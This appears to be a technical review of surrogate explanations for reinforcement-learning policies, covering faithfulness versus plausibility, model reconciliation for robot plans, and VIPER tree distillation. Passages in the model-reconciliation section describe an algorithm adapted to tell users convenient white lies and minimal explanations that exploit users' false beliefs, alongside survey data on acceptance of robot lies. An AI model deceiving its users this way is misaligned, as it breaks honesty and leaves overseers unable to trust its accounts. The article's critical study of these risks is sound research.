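# Unfaithful surrogate explanations of learned policies and the false reassurance they can give

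## Policies, surrogates and explanations

A surrogate explanation explains the behaviour of a machine-learned system by describing a second, simpler model. Such explanations are common in explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make trained agents' choices understandable to the people who build them or work beside them. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, it comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Many of these agents now use neural networks, which people cannot read like a set of instructions. Researchers therefore fit a readable model to the network's behaviour, or to the task, and base the explanation on that model.

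A robot that carries drinks to the residents of a care home can serve as an example. At each moment its sensors deliver a *state*, a list of features such as the distance to the resident, whether the gripper holds a glass, whether somebody is standing in the corridor and whether the corridor light is on. Its *actions* are to drive forward, turn, wait, grasp and hand over. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts. A *reward function* scores the result, for example 10 for a glass delivered, minus 20 for a collision and minus 1 for every second that passes. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, written π(s) = a. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole run, so a well-trained robot will wait a few seconds to avoid a collision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières,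 2025) describes the same components in general form under their usual name, a Markov decision process.

If the policy were a short list of rules, an inspector could look up the reason for any action. A neural policy instead takes in features as numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Each layer passes its results to the next, which repeats the process, until the last layer produces a score for each action. An inspector can see all of this arithmetic, but none of the intermediate numbers is labelled. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language software, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) contrast neural networks with decision trees, which reach an answer through a branching series of tests. Every node of a tree is a rule, but it is far from clear what a node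 of a network represents or how it contributes to the output. Even finding a particular piece of information inside a network does not explain its output, because the network may well not use that information. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical features, such as tense, that were irrelevant to the task.

One way around the difficulty is to train a policy in a readable form from the start. Another is to build an agent that plans with an explicit model of its actions and goals. Such an agent can explain itself by model reconciliation, telling the user the parts of its model that, once added to the user's own model, make the plan optimal there. Surrogate explanations are *post hoc*, meaning that people build them after training, using a process that played no part in the decision. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations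 with Large Language Models*, write that they appeal to many researchers who do not want to sacrifice accuracy for a readable policy. Saulières counts 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly, some of them for reasons other than explanation.

### Two kinds of surrogate

The word "surrogate" can mean a readable substitute for the policy or for parts of the task in which the policy operates, and Saulières uses it in both senses.

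A surrogate of the policy predicts which action the agent takes in each state. Its makers train it on the actions that the policy takes in many states, a process called *distillation*. They would let the care-home robot run for some weeks, record each state and the action that followed, and fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the general method as sampling some inputs, running the black box on each, and fitting a model from a simple class to the pairs of inputs and outputs. Since the labels here are the policy's own actions, a good tree reproduces the policy's mistakes too.

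Surrogates are simple only in a relative sense. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees fitted to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 runs, with 50 features per state. The fitting aims to minimize the number of pairs on which tree and policy disagree, within a depth limit. With the limit set at 15 levels, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes. A person can follow one path through a tree of that size, but hardly the whole tree.

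According to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), most distillation techniques rely solely on reducing the distance between the surrogate's behaviour and the original policy's. That criterion does not take into account how the policy arrived at its action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, adds that such a surrogate is based only on the states that came up in the example runs and may fail in new ones. It also points out that the user gets an explanation of the approximation, not of the original policy.

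A surrogate can also model the task instead of the policy, describing what each action requires, what it does and what it costs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build such models, expressed in concepts that the user supplies, and illustrate them with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key, and a user asks why it does not walk left instead. The explanation is that "move left" has a *precondition*, a fact that must hold before the agent can carry out the action. The precondition is that there is no skull on the left, and it was false. The user then suggests attacking the skull, an action that Sreedharan and colleagues added to the game for this illustration. The explanation is that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the agent's whole plan costs 20.

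Both answers are about the game. Sreedharan and colleagues state that they take no position on how AI systems reach their decisions. But they assume that the agent's decision process is sound for its own model of the task. If so, we can infer a good deal about its choice from the facts of the task, because it will not pick a plan that it can recognise as failing. Learning a policy by trial and reward does not by itself ensure such soundness.

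In the care home, "driving into an occupied corridor causes a collision" is a true statement about the corridor, and it would stay true if the engineers replaced the robot's policy with one that waits at random. It therefore supports the claim that waiting was sensible, but not the claim that the robot waited for that reason. A surrogate of the policy can predict that the robot will wait without any information about what would happen if it drove on. A reader who sees only the sentence "the robot waited because the corridor was occupied" cannot tell whether it came from a model of the environment or a surrogate of the policy.

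### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

*Fidelity* is the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which surrogate and policy choose the same action. With π for the policy, π̂ for the surrogate and D for a set of test states,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they differ. The test in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* used 20,000 state-action pairs held back from the fitting, so a fidelity of 0.95 would mean 1,000 disagreements. The measure has no direct application to a surrogate of the task, which chooses no actions. Sreedharan and colleagues instead calculate a probability that a learned precondition or cost is correct.

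*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that determine the policy's action, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularize the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they complain that researchers often conflate the two. Some authors add to the confusion by also calling faithfulness "fidelity". Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. Asking people for their own reasons and presenting these as the model's would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

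An explanation can have high fidelity and high plausibility and still be unfaithful. Suppose a motion sensor controls the light in the care-home corridor, so that in every recorded run the light is on exactly when somebody is there, and the network has come to depend on the light alone. A tree that tests for a person and a tree that tests for the light will both match the network's action in every recorded state, so the fitting criterion gives no reason to prefer either. If the procedure selects the tree that tests for a person, the robot's display will read "I waited because somebody was in the corridor". Fidelity is 1, and the carers will find the sentence convincing because it gives the reason a careful person would have had. But the person's presence affected the decision only through the light, so if the bulb fails, the robot will drive on towards anyone standing there.

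If a surrogate and a policy choose different actions, that counts against the surrogate's faithfulness, because a surrogate that would have driven on cannot explain why the policy waited. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Inferring the same reasons from the same actions requires this assumption. Lyu and colleagues reject it, and their counterexample seems decisive, since different sorting algorithms produce identical lists by quite different procedures.

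Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users should not be the judges of whether an explanation is faithful, because users who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasons.

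Practitioners report cases that look much like the corridor. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners who use explanation tools for reinforcement learning. One described a self-driving car that accelerated, which the tool attributed to a traffic light about to turn green. The practitioner did not believe the policy could make that inference and suspected that the road ran downhill, though the interview does not establish the cause. The tool had learned from explanations written by human observers. Jacovi and Goldberg single out this arrangement as one that produces plausible explanations without any guarantee that they are faithful. Another participant found that the tool gave similar explanations in two similar situations where the policy made opposite decisions.

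Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every surrogate is an approximation, so it will always differ from the policy on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks or regions of the input.

### From the policy to the user's belief

Users rarely see a surrogate whole. What reaches them has passed through several hands:

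policy → surrogate → displayed extract → sentence → user's belief

Zhang and colleagues built a system that goes from an agent's policy to a written explanation. Their main setting is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble. They distil the policy into a decision tree, trace the path through the tree that leads to the action in the current state, and give that path as text to a large language model, which writes the explanation. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023) described the same three steps earlier.

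A surrogate tree may choose a different action from the policy, or the same action for different reasons. One practitioner interviewed by Wu and colleagues had distilled a game-playing policy into a tree. The resulting explanations were trivial for simple moves and obviously incorrect for sophisticated ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of such simple models.

The extract then omits parts of the surrogate. A path through a tree of depth 15 with some 1,800 tests shows at most 15 of them. Explanations drawn from task models can be selective too. Sreedharan and colleagues report a single missing precondition even where several are missing, because research on human explanation supports selective answers. Such an explanation may be correct, but the user may still think that the reported precondition was the only obstacle.

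Describing the extract in words adds meaning that it does not contain. Zhang and colleagues concede that a decision tree "does *not* explicitly model causality", but use its rules to infer what the agent may intend. In one of their examples, the path for the engineer contains tests for unexplored rooms and none for rubble. They infer that the engineer is interested in exploring and is choosing to ignore rubble in plain view. The path contains only tests and an action, so the interest and the choice come from their interpretation.

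The last link is the reader. Zhang and colleagues observed that laypeople tend to struggle to spot invented facts in an explanation. Even an accurate sentence can lead to a false belief, as when a carer reads why the robot waited in one corridor on one afternoon and concludes that it notices people everywhere. Care at a later link does not correct a mistake made at an earlier one, so a language model that turns the corridor path into flawless English still passes on the mistake about the light.

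What a surrogate explanation establishes about a policy depends on how its makers fitted, tested and reported the surrogate. User satisfaction has no bearing on this. Only studies with people can show what they take an explanation to establish, and Saulières found user studies in just 55 of 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning. People have *false reassurance* when their confidence in the policy rests on the explanation and exceeds what the explanation establishes. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all in this situation.

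## What an explicit agent model guarantees

When an agent has an explicit model, we can explain its plan by quoting the model that produced it, without a surrogate. The difficulty is deciding which parts to quote. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people who find a robot's plan odd may have a different model of the task. It proposes model reconciliation, which corrects the person's model.

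### Two models and one plan

A planning model M consists of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action has a cost, preconditions, and effects that make some facts true and others false. A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in M, and infinite if it does not. Let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. A plan is optimal in M if its cost is C*(M).

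Model reconciliation involves two such models. The robot plans with Mᴿ, and Mᴴ is the human's idea of what Mᴿ contains. The robot finds a plan π* that is optimal in its own model. The human needs an explanation when the same plan is not optimal in theirs:

$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*(M^R) \quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*(M^H)$$

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Fetch may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso, so in the robot's model the action "move" has two preconditions, that the arm is tucked and the robot is crouching. The action "tuck" achieves both, because the torso has to come down for the arm to rest on the base. A separate action, "crouch", only lowers the torso. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block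 down.

The human's model lacks three of these facts: "move" requires a tucked arm, "move" requires a crouch, and "tuck" lowers the torso. The human therefore expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put the block down. The robot's plan has four actions, but three would be enough in the human's model.

The human needs only one correction, that the robot's arm must be tucked for it to move. Once the human accepts this, the three-step plan no longer works and the robot's four-step plan is optimal in both models.

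### Complete and monotonic explanations

Let D be the set of all differences between the two models, and let Mᴴ + E be the human's model after the robot has disclosed a subset E of them. An explanation E is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the corrected model:

$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*(M^H + E)$$

A complete explanation may stop working when the human learns more. Suppose the human has accepted that moving requires a tucked arm, and later learns that it also requires a crouch. The human still does not know that tucking lowers the torso, so the robot's plan now seems to fail at the move. In the human's model, the robot should have tucked and crouched separately.

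An explanation is *monotonic* if no further disclosure can upset it in this way. The plan must remain optimal for every larger set of disclosures:

$$C(\pi^*, M^H + E') = C^*(M^H + E') \quad\text{for every } E' \text{ with } E \subseteq E' \subseteq D$$

For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation is that tucking also makes the robot crouch and that moving requires a crouch. The only fact the robot has not disclosed is that moving requires a tucked arm, and this cannot make the plan look worse because the plan already includes a tuck.

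Chakraborti and colleagues compare these explanations with two that need no search. A "plan patch" includes every difference that concerns an action in the plan, and a "model patch" includes all differences.

| Explanation | Disclosures for Fetch | Always complete? | Always monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 | No | No |
| Model patch | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimally complete | 1 | Yes | No |
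| Minimally monotonic | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The plan patch can fail when the human's false belief about an action outside the plan makes another plan look better.

### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm first breaks each model into short statements, such as "move has the precondition hand-tucked". It then applies A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to a space in which every point is a possible model:

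1. Start with the human's model and an empty explanation.
2. Take the candidate model that needed the fewest changes, and compute the cheapest plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, return the changes made so far.
4. Otherwise, create new candidates that are each one statement closer to the robot's model, and go back to step 2.

In the Fetch example, the search has three candidates after one change. Adding "tuck lowers the torso" leaves the three-step plan in place. Adding "move requires a crouch" makes the robot's plan fail, because tucking does not produce a crouch in this candidate. Adding "move requires a tucked arm" makes the robot's plan optimal, so the search ends.

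The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of model differences that can stay undisclosed without any risk to the plan's optimality. The explanation consists of the remaining differences.

Step 2 is slow because it solves a planning problem for every candidate. On one problem in a block-stacking domain, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The resulting explanations can be short. In another test on that domain, two or three disclosures out of ten were enough, but in a delivery domain with five differences, the shortest complete explanation contained four or all five.

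Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, including whether the plan works in the candidate model and whether each action serves a later action or the goal. In two delivery problems, the shortcut stopped after three disclosures, although the shortest complete explanation had five. The human would have received three true statements, but the plan would still not have been optimal in the resulting model.

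### The guarantees

If the robot's plan is optimal in its own model and the robot knows the human's model, these explanations come with four guarantees.

- Every statement is true of the model that the agent used. The search may only add statements that the robot's model contains and delete statements that it lacks.
- The plan is no worse than any *foil*, meaning any alternative that the user might have expected. In the corrected model, each alternative either fails or costs at least as much. This follows from completeness, so plan patches and the shortcut do not provide it.
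- A monotonic explanation survives further disclosure. Whatever else the user learns about the robot's model, the plan remains optimal.
- A lie has a definition: it is a statement that contradicts the agent's model. An inspector with access to the model can look up each statement and check.

Users with a particular alternative in mind may not need a comparison with every alternative. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, let users name the alternatives, or foils, and require only that the plan cost no more than those. The explanation can then be shorter, but it covers only the named foils, and the user may then ask about another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a related method, which temporarily adds the user's question to the agent's own model as a constraint. For Fetch, the constraint might forbid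 a tuck. The planner would then find no plan, which tells the user that the goal can't be reached in that model without a tuck.

### What the guarantees depend on

The agent's model may be wrong about the world. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The robot's perception software may mistakenly record a closed drawer as open. If the user then asks why the robot cannot open the drawer, it may answer that the drawer is already open. This answer is faithful to the robot's model, even though the model is wrong. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system then overwrites the entry. The robot uses the same entry to work out which actions are possible, so the correction also changes what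 it can do. The user can correct the mistake because the explanation faithfully reports what the model contains. However, users usually cannot teach the robot a new skill or a new type of object without an expert's help.

The comparison with foils also requires a sound planner. If a bug makes the planner return a suboptimal plan, the explanation may present a mistake as the best choice. One remedy is for the planner to produce a certificate of optimality that others can check. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) reports that such certificates are still at an early stage, and describes a method that expresses the claim of optimality as a proof that an off-the-shelf program can verify. This does not help where planners cannot find optimal plans. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) considers tasks that combine discrete actions with continuously changing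 quantities, such as the charge of a battery. Optimal planning for these tasks is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case. An explanation may still be able to show that a plan works, or that it beats certain foils.

The robot also needs a good estimate of the human's model, which Chakraborti and colleagues simply assume it has. Besch and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in assistive robotics, because it would be cumbersome for users to spell out everything they believe. If the estimate is wrong, the explanation is still true of the robot's model but may not address the user's confusion. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a warehouse robot that makes a detour to its docking station. Telling a new employee that the station recharges the robot does not help if the employee believes the battery is full.

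Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues train a predictor on people's judgements instead of using an explicit model of the user. The predictor estimates whether a user will find a step understandable after receiving certain messages, and the system looks for the least burdensome messages that should work. In their survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) warn that explanations produced this way may no longer be true, but merely whatever users find satisfying. The danger seems real but avoidable. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues derive all their messages from the agent's model, so the system can choose only among true statements. A designer who dropped this restriction would be optimising for plausibility alone.

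The formal definitions assume that the human can compute optimal plans as well as the robot can, but even a user with the right model may fail to see that a plan is optimal. In a later paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) gave 27 participants an outdated map of a building and asked them to supervise a simulated search-and-rescue robot, judging whether its plans were optimal or merely workable. Participants could request explanations in the form of corrections to the map, and those who did overwhelmingly reached the right judgement. They also tended to notice when a plan patch showed only that the plan would work. But about a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation of a plan that was already optimal on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the cautious play that their scoring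 system encouraged and to people not being optimal planners. They had supplied the outdated map, so they knew how each participant's information was wrong, whereas a robot outside the laboratory would have to guess.

Finally, the explanation justifies the plan but does not describe the search that found it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish explanations of the planning algorithm, which help its developers find bugs, from explanations based on the model, which are more useful to end users. Model-based explanations work for any algorithm because we can evaluate a plan against the model without knowing how it was found. Two planners that search differently but find the same plan will therefore receive the same explanation. If several plans tie for best, the explanation shows that the agent's plan is one of them but not why the agent chose it.

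The explanation is still relevant to the agent's behaviour. If engineers removed both preconditions of "move" from Fetch's model, a sound planner would leave out the tuck. The facts in the model determine which plans the agent can choose, even though they do not describe how it searches for one.

### Omission and white lies

A short explanation can omit something that matters. After the two-part monotonic explanation for Fetch, the human knows that moving requires a crouch and that tucking produces one, but not that the arm must be tucked. Crouching without tucking would therefore be just as good in the human's model, although that plan fails at the move in the robot's model. The explanation still meets its guarantee, since the robot's plan is no worse than the alternative. But a person who takes over the controls may act on the false belief and topple the robot.

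Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati acknowledge that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, because the agent may be relying on the human's false beliefs to keep them short. Chakraborti and colleagues defend the practice by pointing out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. This defence is reasonable if the user only wants to judge the plan, but weaker if the user will later operate the robot or predict what it will do in other situations. A model patch is safer for those purposes, though it may be too long to be practical.

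White lies go further, because they contradict the agent's model. The algorithm can produce them with a small modification that lets it make any change to the human's model, instead of only changes that agree with the agent's. It can then look for the most convenient falsehood that makes the plan seem optimal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati observe that this gives the algorithm many more possible changes to search, so telling the truth may be computationally easier.

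*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a case in which a white lie would be tempting. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake, and one asks why the other is taking a roundabout route. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and a true explanation works only if it mentions all of them. It would be quicker to say falsely that a certain door is blocked, which would also make the route look sensible.

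They put this and similar scenarios to 147 people, who imagined either two human teammates, a robot explaining itself to a human, or a human explaining something to a robot. Respondents were fairly receptive to the lie about the door, and about 60% of those who imagined a human explaining something to a robot approved of it. When the researchers added that the teammate being lied to would probably find out, approval held up only where that teammate was a robot. Because the rescue was imaginary, we can't infer from these opinions how people would react to discovering that a real robot had lied to them. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suspect that people might judge a robot more harshly for a lie that went wrong than for an honest mistake.

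### The same guarantees for a neural policy

None of the four guarantees holds for an explanation of a neural policy, even when it looks exactly like an explanation of a plan. For example, "Moving left requires that there is no skull on the left", which Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues derived for *Montezuma's Revenge*, has the same form as "moving requires a tucked arm".

The statement about the skull cannot be true of the agent's own model, because a network that maps states directly to actions does not use a list of preconditions. It comes from a separate symbolic model learned from samples, and Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that the learned connection between such symbols and the agent's data will be "noisy at best". The statement may well be true of the game, but deleting the precondition from the symbolic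 model would not change how the network plays. Fetch, by contrast, would stop tucking its arm if engineers deleted the corresponding preconditions from its model.

The comparison with foils fails because training does not prove that a policy is optimal. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues extend the definition of a complete explanation to policies. They describe the task by its transition probabilities, its rewards and the weight it gives to later rewards, and look for a set of these that, once disclosed, makes the policy optimal in the human's model. Disclosing all of them always works, but only because the researchers assume that the agent's policy is optimal in its own model. They also note that few people could take in an entire policy unless the task is tiny, and they mostly explain only behaviour that the user has just seen.

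If the policy is not optimal, true statements can make it look better than it is. Suppose the care-home robot has learned to reach a resident's room by a long detour. A carer asks why and is told, correctly, that the main corridor is usually crowded at that hour. In the carer's model, the detour is now the best route. But the robot has never learned to use a short service corridor, which the carer does not know about. The explanation meets the formal condition for completeness, yet the carer wrongly concludes that the robot has chosen well. The engineers could test the policy against the service corridor in a simulator, but only if someone thought to include that route.

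For the same reason, an explanation is no longer guaranteed to survive further disclosure. If the policy is not optimal in an accurate model of the task, disclosing that whole model will reveal this, so no monotonic explanation of the policy can exist. A surrogate fitted to the policy's actions raises a further problem, because monotonicity concerns a fixed list of differences between two known models, and the facts the network depends on are not on any list. A carer who was told that the robot waits for people may later learn that it responds to the corridor light, which overturns the earlier explanation.

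A false statement about a neural policy is still false, but an inspector has no written model to check it against. Comparing the statement with the surrogate shows only whether the wording matches the surrogate. Comparing it with the environment doesn't help, because a true statement about the corridor may have nothing to do with the robot's decision.

In their chapter on deception, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati themselves say one could argue that post hoc reconstructions are a form of lying, since the agent never explicitly used the model it communicates. This would include the explanations they describe in an earlier chapter, which use the method from *Montezuma's Revenge*. They set this sense aside "to simplify the discussion" and reserve the word "lying" for cases in which the agent communicates information it knows to be false.

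Their narrower definition fits ordinary usage, in which a liar must know better. But choosing a definition for its simplicity doesn't show that the reconstructions are honest. The definition also fits surrogates awkwardly. A surrogate explanation can be completely wrong about the policy without counting as a lie, because the network has no written beliefs for the explanation to contradict and the program that writes the explanation has access only to the surrogate.

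An explanation can be acceptable without retracing the agent's reasoning. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) contrasts a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula and then explains the solution using a figure with one that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. Most people would object only to the story about the cup. In a scenario from the survey by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, a teammate explains a route by saying that two parts of the building have no connection on the upper side, which is true but was not used in planning the route. Only 15% of respondents objected when both teammates were human, and support was even higher when one was a robot. However, the teammate had planned with a map, and anyone could check the statement against it. A neural policy has no such map, so people who accept its explanations just as readily have no comparable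 way to verify them.

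## Distilling a policy into a decision tree, and what a proof about the tree covers

Engineers can distil a neural policy into a decision tree, which is much easier to check. The tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each, so a program can trace every region through the task and search for failures. The usual reference for this approach is the VIPER algorithm. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented it as a way to produce a tree that could replace the network and come with proofs about its behaviour. Other researchers use distilled trees to explain a network that continues to choose the actions, and then it matters whether a proof is about the tree or the network.

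### Why copying the network's own runs is not enough

The simplest form of distillation fits the tree only to recordings of the network at work. If the care-home robot's network always keeps to the middle of the corridor, the recordings will contain no states in which the robot is close to a wall. Sooner or later the tree will make a small steering error and the robot will drift towards the wall. Because the recordings contain no examples of how to get back, the tree is likely to make further errors there.

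*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports this in two video games. In a racing game, a program that learned from a human driver's laps kept falling off the track, and training on more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that ended up right next to one often stayed stuck there.

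They also cite a bound on the damage. Let π* be the expert, π̂ the learner, and J the expected total cost of a run of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

T appears squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. On some tasks the loss in performance does grow this fast.

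The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states that the learner reached, adds these answers to the data, and trains a new learner on everything collected so far. After enough rounds, at least one of the learners satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

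Here ε_N is the error of the best available learner on the states collected over all N rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a run of 200 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first bound on the extra cost is 40. If u is 5, the main term of the second bound is 1. After 15 rounds, the DAgger learner no longer fell off the track in the racing game.

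The improvement depends on mistakes being easy to correct. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is about as large as T and the second bound is no better than the first.

### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER adapts DAgger to this problem by paying more attention to states in which a mistake would be expensive. The network plays the expert, and each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it reaches. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that.
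2. Ask the network for its action in each of these states.
3. Add the new pairs of states and actions to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a fresh sample from all the pairs, favouring states with a high weight.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm for building decision trees.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs each. The engineers in the care home would need to do such runs in a simulator, since the early trees would drive badly.

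The weight of a state comes from two quantities. V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total reward if the agent takes action a first and the network then takes over. The weight is the difference between carrying on as the network would and taking the worst possible action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose two of the care-home robot's states both have V = 10. In an empty corridor, the worst action wastes half a second, lowering the total to 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. In a crowded doorway, the worst action leads to five collisions at minus 20 each, lowering the total to −90, so the weight is 100. If both states occur equally often in the data, the doorway will appear 200 times as often as the corridor in the new sample. A small tree fitted to that sample will tend to copy the network in the doorway and may well differ from it in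 the corridor, where the choice of action matters little.

Some networks output a probability for each action but no estimate of future reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may not be the most dangerous one.

Bastani and colleagues report that the weighting makes trees much smaller. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger without weights. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce this advantage. In their Pong experiments, trees of equal size did about equally well with and without the weights. They suggest several possible reasons, including poor estimates of Q and their use of a different kind of tree.

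### What the theorem bounds

Bastani and colleagues prove a theorem about Q-DAgger, the general method behind VIPER. With J now standing for the negative of the expected total reward, and with enough rounds, it is very likely that one of the learners satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_w + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where ε_w is the training error after weighting each state by w(s). The factor u has gone, because the weights already take account of how much a mistake costs. If the learner is accurate in the critical states, its total reward cannot fall far below the network's.

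The proof requires a convex loss function, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The loss for decision trees is not convex, and Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. The theorem therefore explains why the weighting is sensible but does not strictly cover the trees that VIPER produces, and the evidence that those trees perform well comes from running them.

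Even where the theorem holds, it is about reward and does not imply that learner and network usually choose the same action. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the policy that matches the expert more often earns less reward. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The expert goes left, turns off just before the end of the row and collects the highest reward. A policy that always goes left copies the expert at every step but one, misses the turning and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert at almost every step, yet finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

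In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled a network that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft into a decision tree. The network scored 149 on average and the tree scored 233. They suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But a tree that outscores its network by so much must be choosing different actions in states that matter, so it is a doubtful guide to the network. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that performance alone does not show how far a distilled controller matches or explains the network.

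The theorem also doesn't show why the network chooses its actions. Training the tree uses only the network's actions and the values of Q, so the weights cannot distinguish the corridor tree that tests for a person from the one that tests for the light. The weighting only adds copies of the states in which somebody is in the corridor, and the light is on in every copy.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

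Once they had the trees, Bastani and colleagues verified four properties:

| Task | Property | Size of tree | Time | Scope of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | The paddle never misses the ball | 31 nodes before repair | Under 5 seconds | All starts in the upper half of the screen, with a minimum vertical speed |
| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole stays up | 3 nodes are enough for full reward | 1.5 seconds | First 10 steps, linear approximation of the physics |
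| Cart-pole, balancing | The system settles at its goal | 3 nodes | 3.9 seconds | States near the goal, polynomial approximation of the physics |
| Atari Pong | Small changes to the state do not change the action | 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds per state | Five states |

Simplified Pong shows how such a proof works. A ball bounces around the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom edge. Within each region of the tree the action is fixed, so the next state is a linear function of the current one. The game can therefore be written as a long list of linear conditions, and a program called a solver searches for a starting state from which the ball does not return to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the ball always keeps returning and the player never loses.

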